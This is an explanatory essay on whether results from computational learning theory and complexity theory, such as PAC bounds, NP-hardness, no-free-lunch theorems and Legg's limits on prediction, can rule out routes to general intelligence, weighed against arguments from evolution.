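# Whether theoretical limits on learning can rule out particular routes to general intelligence

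## Learning as a search with costs

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what machines can learn from examples, and with what resources. Some of its theorems describe methods that work. Others set limits by showing that no procedure of a certain kind can learn a certain thing, or can learn it in a feasible time. Today's AI systems get most of their abilities from training, so these limits raise the question of whether mathematics could show in advance that training will not produce general intelligence.

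General intelligence here means the ability to handle about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. People cannot solve every conceivable problem, so a proof that no machine can solve some problem does not by itself show that machines cannot have general intelligence.

The definition is loose, which is a problem because a theorem applies only to things that are exactly defined. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, met this difficulty when trying to restate sceptical arguments about language models as precise claims. Unlike the terms of the theory of computation, "human-level language generation" has no exact definition. One candidate is a broadened Turing test, which a system passes if people, including experts, cannot tell its language from a person's in any setting. Not every sceptic would accept that test, and it relies on human judges,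 whom nobody has described mathematically. Any proof about general intelligence therefore has to use a mathematical stand-in for it, and the choice of stand-in deserves as much scrutiny as the proof.

### Training as a choice among programs

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) treats learning as any way of acquiring a program other than explicit programming. People can recognise a table without being able to state the procedure they use. Nobody can write such a procedure down for a machine, so it would be especially useful if the machine could learn it from examples.

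*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates learning with papayas. Someone tastes a number of them, notes the colour and softness of each and whether it was tasty, and wants a rule for predicting whether other papayas will be tasty. The rule is a *hypothesis*, a program that takes the description of a new case and returns an answer. The *learner* is the procedure that takes the examples and returns the hypothesis, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of programs it can choose from. A neural network's design fixes the class. Each setting of the network's numerical weights amounts to one program, and training picks a setting.

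Usually many hypotheses fit the data. Suppose every tasty papaya so far was soft and orange, and every bad one was hard and green. Then "soft ones are tasty" and "orange ones are tasty" fit equally well, but they give different answers for a soft green papaya. Every learner that answers new cases has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one such hypothesis to another. The bias may be a deliberate preference for short rules, or a side effect of a neural network's design or of the way training adjusts its weights.

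The last ingredient is the *distribution*, which is how likely each example is to turn up. The theory normally assumes the same distribution in training and in use. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why with the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah, since that learning may be worthless in a rain forest.

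A *route* to general intelligence is a way of trying to reach it, defined by its data, learner, network design and budget. One route is to train a network of a given design to predict the next word of web text, by making many small corrections to its weights with a given amount of computing. Another is to reward the same network for success at tasks in a simulated world. Theorems about learning usually specify some of these four components and leave the rest open.

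### Probably approximately correct

Valiant's paper also supplied the definition of successful learning on which most later theorems rest. Kun (2014), in *probably approximately correct a formal theory of learning*, explains it as a guessing game. One player secretly picks an interval on the number line, then hands out numbers from some source and says whether each lies inside the interval. The other player has to guess the interval. Finitely many numbers cannot pin down the endpoints exactly, so the guesser's error is measured by how often the guess would mislabel further numbers from the same source. If the guesser usually ends up with a small error, whatever interval and source the first player chose, the problem is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable.

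The error parameter ε is the share of new cases that the learner's hypothesis may get wrong, and the confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the learner misses that standard. Servedio explains that neither can be zero in general, because rare cases may never appear among the examples and an unlucky draw may produce a wholly unrepresentative sample. A learner PAC-learns a class of target rules if, for every target in the class, every distribution, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a hypothesis with error at most ε.

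How many examples does this take? Suppose the learner always finds a hypothesis that fits all of its examples. Then the following number is enough:

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula adds a small term for confidence to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, then divides the sum by the error one is willing to tolerate.

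The formula follows from a bound on the chance that a bad hypothesis, meaning one whose error exceeds ε, agrees with all the examples. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). This bound equals δ when m has the value given by the formula.

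Now suppose papayas have 100 yes-or-no attributes, and each rule lists which attributes a tasty papaya must have and which it must lack. A rule requires, forbids or ignores each attribute, so there are 3^100 rules, about 5 × 10^47. About 11,450 papayas are enough to learn a rule with an error of at most 1%, at 99% confidence. Halving the allowed error doubles that number. Keeping the error at 1% but cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 920 papayas.

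The logarithm keeps the number of examples small. There are about 2^N programs of N bits, and the logarithm of 2^N is about 0.69 × N, so the examples needed grow with the length of the program sought rather than the number of competing programs. A target that some billion-bit program computes would take about 70 billion examples at 1% error, which is a lot but far less than 2 to the power of a billion. The guarantee holds only if some program in the class gets every case right and the examples come from the distribution on which the program will later work.

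### Examples, time and size

*Sample complexity* is the number of examples needed to learn something, regardless of how much computation it takes. The formula covers only sample complexity. It assumes that the learner finds a hypothesis that fits the examples and does not measure how long that takes.

A quick method for learning the papaya rules goes back to Valiant's paper. The learner starts with a rule that requires every attribute and its opposite, so a papaya must be soft and not soft, orange and not orange, and so on. For each tasty papaya, the learner removes every requirement that the papaya fails to meet. If the first tasty papaya is soft, orange, small and unspotted, the learner removes "not soft", "not orange", "large" and "spotted". If the next is soft, orange, large and unspotted, it also removes "small". The requirements left at the end form the hypothesis. This is the most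 demanding rule that fits the examples, and choosing it is the learner's inductive bias. With 100 attributes and 11,450 papayas, the method makes at most about 2.3 million checks, which a laptop can do in a moment. With the same examples and hypothesis class, a learner that instead tried the 3^100 rules one after another, at 10^18 a second, could need more than 10^22 years.

Computer scientists judge whether a computation is feasible by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. *Polynomial* time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. *Exponential* time is multiplied by a fixed factor with each unit added to the input, as 2^n is. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2^n is 1,024. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second, and one more unit of input would double that time. A problem is *tractable* if some method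 solves it in polynomial time.

This is a convention, and it misclassifies some extreme cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that it counts a method taking n^1000 steps as feasible, though nobody could run it, and one taking 2^(0.000001n) steps as infeasible, though it would be quick on any input likely to come up.

A longer program also takes more examples to identify, as the formula shows, and more memory to store. The program must run fast enough to be useful, so Servedio counts a learner as running in time t only if its hypothesis can also answer a new case within time t. Otherwise, a learner could postpone all the hard computation until it was given a new case.

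### Easy to check, hard to find

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. A standard example of an NP problem is the travelling-salesman problem of deciding whether there is a round trip through a set of cities no longer than a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its legs, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, though most researchers expect that they are not.

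*BPP* extends P by allowing the method to make random choices. The method must still run in polynomial time and, on every input, answer correctly with probability of at least two thirds. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes mistakes as rare as one likes. BPP matters here because learners draw random samples, and neural networks usually start from random weights. Theorems about such learners often assume that BPP does not contain all of NP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy describes both assumptions as widely believed and unproved.

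A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. To show this, one uses a *reduction*, a quick translation of one problem into another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a small one. It starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all hold at once. For example:

- A or B or C
- not A, or B, or not C
- A, or not B, or not C

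The second problem is to decide whether one can pick k dots, no two of them joined, from a drawing in which lines join some of the dots. The list of conditions becomes a drawing with one dot for each alternative in each condition, nine in all. Lines join the three dots of each condition into a triangle, and also join every pair of dots that contradict each other, such as A and not A. Any three dots with no two joined must then come from different conditions and cannot contradict each other. One such choice is B from the first condition, B from the second and A from the third, so making A and B true satisfies the whole list. Making the drawing takes little time even for long lists, so a fast method for the dot problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-hard, so the dot problem is NP-hard too.

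To show that learning is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem *into* a learning problem. Translating learning into a hard problem instead is an easy mistake to make, and it proves nothing about the difficulty of learning, since one can always restate an easy problem in a needlessly difficult form.

Finding a short program that fits a set of examples is a search problem in NP, because a candidate program is easy to check by running it on the examples. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the general version is NP-hard under randomized reductions. The task is to distinguish data that some program of a given size fits completely from data on which every program up to somewhat more than that size does barely better than guessing. In the cases Hirahara constructs, it is easy to find *some* rule that fits by solving a set of linear equations,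 but hard to tell whether a short program would also fit.

If P equalled NP, this difficulty would disappear. Servedio notes that even the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically anything a computer can do quickly on inputs of a fixed length, needs only polynomially many examples. With P = NP, a learner could also find a circuit that fits those examples in polynomial time. So a theorem that an efficiently computable skill takes too long to learn from examples, when the learner may output any efficient program, is a *conditional result* that has to assume at least that P ≠ NP.

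Such assumptions can fail. Hundreds of studies relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes fully exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that the algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). That is still faster growth than any polynomial, so the question of whether P equals NP remains open.

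NP-hardness also describes the *worst case*, the computation needed for the hardest input of each size. The *average case* is the computation needed for typical inputs from some distribution, and it can be far lower. The reduction above shows that graphs built out of triangles in a special way can be hard, but not that the graphs a railway planner works with are hard. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, yet researchers found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003 and had proved by May 2004 that no shorter one exists, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, whereas trying every tour would have been infeasible.

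PAC learning is a worst-case standard because the learner must succeed for every target in the class and under every distribution. A proof that no efficient learner can PAC-learn some class therefore means that each efficient learner fails on at least one target under at least one distribution. That distribution may look nothing like the text, images or tasks used to train AI systems.

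## The difference between closing a route and proving impossibility

"AI cannot learn this" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies which learners, data and machines it covers. Four versions of it, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

- This learner fails on these data.
- Every learner of this kind fails on these data.
- Every efficient learner fails on these data.
- No artificial system can succeed, whatever its data and however people build it.

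One learner's failure does not mean that others will fail. Trying the papaya rules one after another would take hopelessly long, but a learner that strikes out unmet requirements finishes in a moment.

Some limits apply to every learner of a given kind. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons, a very simple type of neural network, cannot compute certain functions, however they are trained. A different network design may still compute those functions.

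A proof that a class of targets is hard to learn shows that every efficient learner fails on some target in the class, which may differ from learner to learner. No single target that an efficient program can compute defeats every efficient learner, because one possible learner ignores its examples and always returns that program. Nobody could build this learner on purpose without already having the program, but it is efficient and it succeeds. A hardness theorem therefore has to concern a whole class of possible targets. Applying such a theorem to human intelligence requires the further premise that the learner starts with no knowledge or bias that would narrow the class to an easier one.

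Even then, engineers could change the data, let the system run experiments, write part of the program by hand or copy some structure from the brain. A proof that no artificial system can succeed would have to cover all of these options. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility results that bear on AI and finds that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

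### Sorting without comparisons

A computer that sorts a million items only by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. The items could start in any of 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million), and the computer has to rearrange each of these differently. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k starting orders. For 2^k to reach 1,000,000!, k must be at least the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000!, which is about 18.5 million. The proof relies on no unproved assumption and covers every comparison method, including those not yet invented.

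*Radix sort* avoids the limit on comparison sorting because it never compares two numbers. To sort nine-digit numbers, the computer puts each number into one of ten bins according to its last digit, gathers up the bins in order, and repeats this for each digit back to the first. Numbers that land in the same bin keep the order they had. With 32, 13 and 31, the pass on the last digit gives 31, 32, 13, and the pass on the first digit gives 13, 31, 32. A million nine-digit numbers take nine million placements. A placement and a comparison may take different amounts of time, but radix sort's advantage grows with the list. At a billion items, comparison methods need about 28.5 comparisons per item, up from 18.5 at a million, while radix sort still needs nine placements.

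Radix sort does not contradict the theorem, which covers only methods that get all their information from comparisons, because radix sort reads digits. It is also less general, since it works only on items that have digits or something like them. The essayist Gwern uses this contrast in *Complexity no Bar to AI* to show what a program can gain by specialising.

Every sorting method also has to look at each item at least once, because an item it skipped could belong anywhere. For a million items, that limit is only a million looks. A proof that covers more methods can never give a higher bound, and it often gives a much lower one.

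### Gaps between a theorem and a route

Gwern was replying to the writer Ramez Naam and others, who had argued that most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, so that AI would not suddenly race far ahead of people. That debate is about superhuman AI. Most of the gaps that Gwern finds in the argument also separate theorems about learning from actual routes:

- A theorem may cover the worst case, while a route meets actual cases. The sorting method Quicksort can take about n² steps on an unlucky list, which its rival merge sort never does, but Quicksort is usually the faster of the two.
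- Hardness theorems describe how costs grow as inputs get larger without limit. They set no figure for inputs of a particular size, and they ignore constant factors, although better code and specialised chips can make a program run orders of magnitude faster.
- A theorem may demand an exact answer where a good one would do. By 2007, researchers had a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.
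- A theorem may rest on an unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP, and it would lose its support if the assumption turned out to be false.
- A theorem may cover one class of methods, as the sorting bound does, and engineers can use another.

Engineers can also change the task. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a person, so a company can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Changing the task helps less with general intelligence, which by definition includes handling tasks in the form people encounter them.

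The main weakness of Gwern's examples, when the subject is learning, is that they are all problems for which people have already found a good method. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, by the philosopher Patricia Rich and colleagues, makes this objection with the example of guessing who will win a competition. If famous competitors usually win, "pick the famous one" is a fast and accurate rule. The link between fame and winning makes the rule work, but it does not help anyone discover the rule. A learner has to discover its method, so the existence of a fast program does not show that the learner will find it.

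Relaxing a problem does not always make it easier. Finding a good approximate answer can be as hard as finding the exact one, as Hirahara's theorem about short programs shows. A problem can also be hard on average, and cryptographers depend on problems that seem to be hard on nearly all inputs.

Anyone who replies that real tasks are easier than the worst case should explain what makes them easier. *Theory Before the Test*, a paper on building theories in psychology, gives the example of an animal planning a foraging trip. The general problem is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal considers at most five sites or if every site has enough food. Under the first explanation, the animal should start to fail at six sites, while under the second it should fail when food is scarce. Without an explanation of this kind, the claim that real tasks are easier is unsupported. Gaps between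 a theorem and real tasks can show that the theorem does not close a route, but they give no reason to think that the route works.

### Sceptical arguments about language models

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the obstacle each argument is based on. These models generate text by predicting each piece from those before it.

| Obstacle | Claim about human-level language |
|---|---|
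| Computability | No computer can generate it, however long it runs |
| Complexity | A computer could generate it, but only in an infeasible time |
| Learnability | A fast enough program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data |
| Capacity | No setting of a language model's weights generates it |
| Category error | Generating it is not a matter of computation |

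The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems is about computability, while the philosopher Jerry Fodor's is about complexity. Fodor argued that human thought has to solve the "frame problem", roughly the problem of working out which facts matter when something changes, and that the general version is intractable. Guerzhoy counts this only as an argument that human-level language *may* be intractable, since nobody claims that people always solve the frame problem exactly.

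Surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to be about something stronger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that human-level AI needs a world model, an internal model of how the world works. Guerzhoy reads this as a complaint that language models lack one. But mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could presumably contain a world model. The remaining question is whether training on text would produce one. Guerzhoy gives the same treatment to Judea Pearl's argument that language models cannot reason about interventions.

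The result partly reflects how Guerzhoy interprets sceptics. When a sceptic says that a model lacks some mechanism, Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning unless there is a reason not to. This rule is sensible for large networks, but it would misclassify a sceptic who meant that no network could contain the mechanism.

Claims about learnability depend on the amount of data and the size of the model, so experiments can overturn them. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that neither the language model GPT-2 nor any other model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's larger successor, GPT-3, could do it. Guerzhoy notes that none of the arguments he could state precisely is close to a proof of its conclusion. These include another learnability argument, the claimed 2024 proof that human-level AI cannot be learned. If learnability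 arguments succeeded, they would close the route of training language models on feasible amounts of text.

### An argument for outright impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), where they compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

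1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in the way this would require.
5. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

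They define a complex system partly as one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which averages can't describe without losing information. They hold that errors in an approximate model of such a system grow exponentially. They also argue that language has no distribution from which anyone could draw adequate training data.

Rapaport denies that general intelligence requires emulating human behaviour, which means reproducing in detail the process behind it. He argues that AI only has to simulate that behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within their range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either.

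Rapaport's other main objection is that the premise about mathematics mixes two senses of "cannot". It could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems (the *epistemic* sense) or that no way to model them can exist (the *logical* sense). Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean the logical sense, and their example is the halting problem, where Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They offer no comparable proof about brains. Their evidence concerns "known" types of model, and when they deny that a new type could help, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

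The argument from growing errors is weaker than it seems, even if it is true of brains, because a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what a particular person will say next. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain in a given town two months from now. The argument from training data is stronger. PAC guarantees require the same distribution in training and in use, so they don't apply if conversation has no stable distribution. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail, and children learn to talk under the same changing conditions.

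### What the existence of brains shows

People are physical systems with general intelligence, so the laws of physics do not forbid it. The conclusion that a computer could have it too depends on the premise that computation can reproduce whatever in the brain produces general intelligence. Most AI researchers accept this premise, but Penrose rejects it because he thinks the brain works in a way that no ordinary computer can match.

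Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have argued that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human intelligence, then engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

Guerzhoy uses the history of life to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks complexity theory rules out human-level language in machines. If P ≠ NP meant that no physical process could tractably produce organisms with human-level language, then the existence of humans would imply either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to accept, since a minority of computer scientists already doubt that P ≠ NP.

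The gaps described above leave a third possibility. Intractability describes how the computation needed to solve the hardest problems in a family grows with problem size, but evolution on Earth faced only one problem of one size. That problem may have been easy, in which case evolution needed no miracle even if P differs from NP.

### Luck in the history of life

The possibility that human-level intelligence evolved through an unlikely event is also harder to dismiss than it seems. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the hypothesis that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10^1000 does. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is called an *observation selection effect*, because the evidence comes only from places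 where the event occurred.

The conclusion to draw from this depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Some philosophers hold that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. On that view, the fact that humans evolved does not by itself favour either hypothesis. Others add that people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. This favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of about 10^1000, which would outweigh nearly any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

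Those who reject the added principle can still use evidence from the fossil record. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Selection effects explain why observers find intelligence among their own ancestors, but give no reason to expect it in octopuses. So the steps from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal were probably not extremely hard. Steps that all these animals share, such as the origin of neurons, could still have taken extraordinary luck, and so could the step from a crow's abilities to a person's.

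The timing of human evolution provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and considers only those who succeed. They spend about the same time on each hard lock, even if one would normally take a million years, and have about that much time left at the end. Earth probably had a little over a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests that the evolution of intelligence involved only a few such hard steps. If there were seven, only 21% of Earth-like planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The model also implies that probably at most one hard step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills et al., 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps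 at all.

Even if evolution needed no luck to produce intelligence, repeating it could take more computation than anyone can realistically obtain, so a route to general intelligence can exist and still be closed in practice. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16. Engineers could need far less, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence and much of it produced other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom cannot tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

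### Whether evolution faced a tractable problem

Cognitive scientists often explain how people can act sensibly without impossible amounts of computation by proposing that the mind is designed so that each decision requires little of it. One theory describes the mind as a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and another describes it as a large set of specialised modules. Evolution supposedly supplied the right rules or modules.

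*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines the task that this leaves to evolution. It assumes a set of situations, a set of possible actions and a score for each action in each situation. The task is to find a mind of a given design whose average score reaches some minimum, which can be well short of the best possible. The paper proves that this is NP-hard for three designs that limit the computation spent on decisions: the toolbox, the modules, and a third that weighs the quality of each decision against the effort of making it. By contrast, a mind that searches exhaustively for the best action is easy to find, because a short program describes it, but it would take far too long to make its decisions.

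Rich and colleagues point out that their result applies to evolution despite its randomness, because random search is also subject to the limits of tractable computation. But the theorem covers arbitrary situations and scores, and life on Earth met only some of these. They suggest that the world must be "friendly" in some way that nobody has yet specified, so that the tasks that arise tend to be ones that minds and evolution can solve. The theorem therefore blocks the inference from "evolution did it" to "the general problem is tractable", without showing that what happened on Earth was unlikely.

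In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) tried to work out which targets evolution can reach without luck. He represents an organism's needs by an *ideal function*, which gives the best response to each combination of conditions. An organism's performance is how closely its responses agree with the ideal ones, averaged over the conditions it meets. In each generation, a limited number of mutants compete. If any are noticeably better than the current form, one of those replaces it. Otherwise, one that is about as good replaces it. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if this process gets close to any function in the class within polynomial numbers of generations, mutants and experiences.

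Suppose the best response is to produce a protein exactly when conditions 1 and 4 both hold. If mutations can add, drop or swap one condition at a time, a rule drawn from n possible conditions has only about n² mutants at each step. Valiant proved that evolution finds such rules when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

Leslie Valiant proved that whatever is evolvable is PAC learnable. A learner with labelled examples can imitate evolution by counting each mutant's correct answers to measure its performance. The converse is false, because evolution depends only on a mutant's overall score and not on which experiences it got wrong, so some functions that are easy to learn from labelled examples are not evolvable. If human abilities evolved in the way the theory describes, an efficient learner could acquire them from the right data, which would refute the claim that every efficient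 learner must fail whatever its data.

### Evolution and recorded behaviour

The difficulty is getting the right data. In Valiant's proof, the learner sees examples of the ideal function, each pairing a situation with the best response. Recordings of human behaviour show what someone did, which may have been a mistake or depended on things the recording leaves out.

Valiant suggests that evolution also had help from a sequence of targets, which present-day recordings do not contain. In his account, complex organisms evolved in many stages, each with a target that was within reach because of a lucky combination of the environment and the results of earlier stages. Simple circuits that were useful in themselves became parts of later ones.

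In other respects, learning from recordings is the easier task. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) describes evolution in Valiant's theory as learning without labelled examples or knowledge of the problem's structure. A language model gets the next word as a label for every word of its training text. But a learner trained on recordings has to match one particular species, while evolution only had to produce some creature that survived.

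Evolution produced a newborn that still had to learn nearly everything specific to its surroundings. Rich and colleagues guess that evolution did only part of the work and that the mind sets up its own strategies. The history of life therefore shows that a learner with an inherited inductive bias can reach general intelligence from one lifetime of acting and seeing the results, but not that a learner with a different bias can reach it from text. Valiant suggests that training data for human-level systems may have to cover what our ancestors learned through evolution. Human writing contains some of that knowledge, because people draw on it whenever they describe an object or a motive, but they seldom state it explicitly.

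## What examples alone cannot settle

People are born with an inductive bias that evolution supplied, and engineers may not know how to copy it. They cannot avoid this problem by building a learner that has no bias and relies on examples alone. A simple counting argument proves that such a learner can only guess about cases it has not seen.

### No free lunch

Suppose papayas have three yes-or-no attributes: soft, orange and spotted. That makes eight kinds of papaya. A complete rule labels each kind tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Someone who has tasted five kinds still has three to predict. Each of those three could be tasty or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 256 rules fit the evidence.

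Each of the three untasted kinds is tasty under exactly four of the eight outcomes, so a learner that predicts "tasty" for all three makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50%. Any other set of predictions has the same average, because "not tasty" is also correct for each kind under four outcomes. A learner that continues the pattern in the five known labels therefore does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite.

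David Wolpert proved the general theorem in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Loosely stated, if only errors on inputs outside the examples count, any two learners outperform each other on equally many targets. Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some examples and choosing the method that does best on them. "Anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst on them, outperforms cross-validation on as many targets as cross-validation outperforms it.

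The theorem does not conflict with PAC learning, because PAC learning's guarantee is useful only for a limited hypothesis class. If the class contains every possible rule for 100 yes-or-no attributes, the logarithm of its size is about 0.69 × 2^100. At an error of 1%, the sample formula gives about 69 times as many examples as there are kinds of papaya, of which there are 2^100.

Limiting the class of functions a learner considers helps only if the class contains a good answer, and learning theory does not identify such a class. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, x, and the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these examples, but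 the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. The first belongs to a class of 361 straight-line functions, and the second to a class of 361 cubics that all begin x³ − 4x². Because the classes are the same size, the theory offers the same protection for both against *overfitting* (doing much worse on new cases than on the examples). It gives no reason to expect the true function in one class rather than the other.

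Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems cannot by itself give a learner the right bias. The counting argument applies again, with whole problems in place of single examples, because every possible next problem fits the record of past problems equally well. They also apply the argument to evolution. Suppose each creature in an unlimited population is born with a random function, and those that answer the day's question wrongly die. After three days the survivors agree about the three questions so far, but on day four they do no better than chance. Selection produces useful answers to new questions only if some functions were more common than others in the first population. In nature they probably were, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

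### The average over all possible worlds

The theorem gives every target the same weight. This amounts to labeling each kind of papaya by tossing a fair coin, and nobody can predict fair coin tosses from earlier ones. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether the targets people care about resemble coin tosses.

Nearly all the targets in the average have no description much shorter than a full list of their labels. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a million kinds of papaya, so each target is a list of about a million labels, one bit each. There are too few short programs to produce many of these lists. Fewer than one list in 10^29 has a program even 100 bits shorter than the list itself. By contrast, a one-line program can produce all million labels for the rule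 "soft papayas are tasty".

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter argue that it is misguided to assume all observations are equally possible. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter argue that one general bias towards simple explanations is enough for all structured problems, without special knowledge of each field. Micah Goldblum and colleagues add evidence from neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They found that network designs made for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even before any training.

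The difficulty with this reply is that simplicity depends on the language of description. A rule that takes one line in one programming language may take many in another. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have simple structure, but ask what that structure is simple relative to, and why anyone should expect it to continue. Pointing to past successes as a reason only raises the counting argument again.

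Their own answer is to measure a program's length from an "information vantage point", which includes all the software and data the learner can already access, so a program that downloads an existing tool counts as short. They consider an ideal predictor that combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. A rival can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. No computer can run the ideal predictor, though. The theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative would have done much better, but the ideal predictor's predictions can still be wrong.

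I think much of this disagreement is about how to justify a bias, but a route to general intelligence needs a bias that fits the world, even if nobody can justify it. The bias from evolution fit the world before anyone could justify it. The no free lunch theorems rule out learning without any bias, but nobody is trying that, because every network design and training method has a bias. AISafety.info makes a similar point, that the theorems hold only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences, in reply to people who use them to argue that fully general intelligence is impossible.

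### No short program learns everything

Even if one bias towards simplicity is enough for all structured problems, no short program can learn everything a computer could produce. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved this in 2006. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives the proof in a few lines.

A predictor guesses each bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it, with no limit on data or computing time. It has learned the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. A sequence made from the opposite of each guess runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every bit wrong, although a person would soon spot the pattern.

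A program can defeat any predictor by running it and outputting the opposite of each guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Random guessing does not help, since the program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit.

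Some predictors do reach this limit. Legg and colleagues also point out that a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. A short program could therefore learn everything people can learn, as long as it fails on other things.

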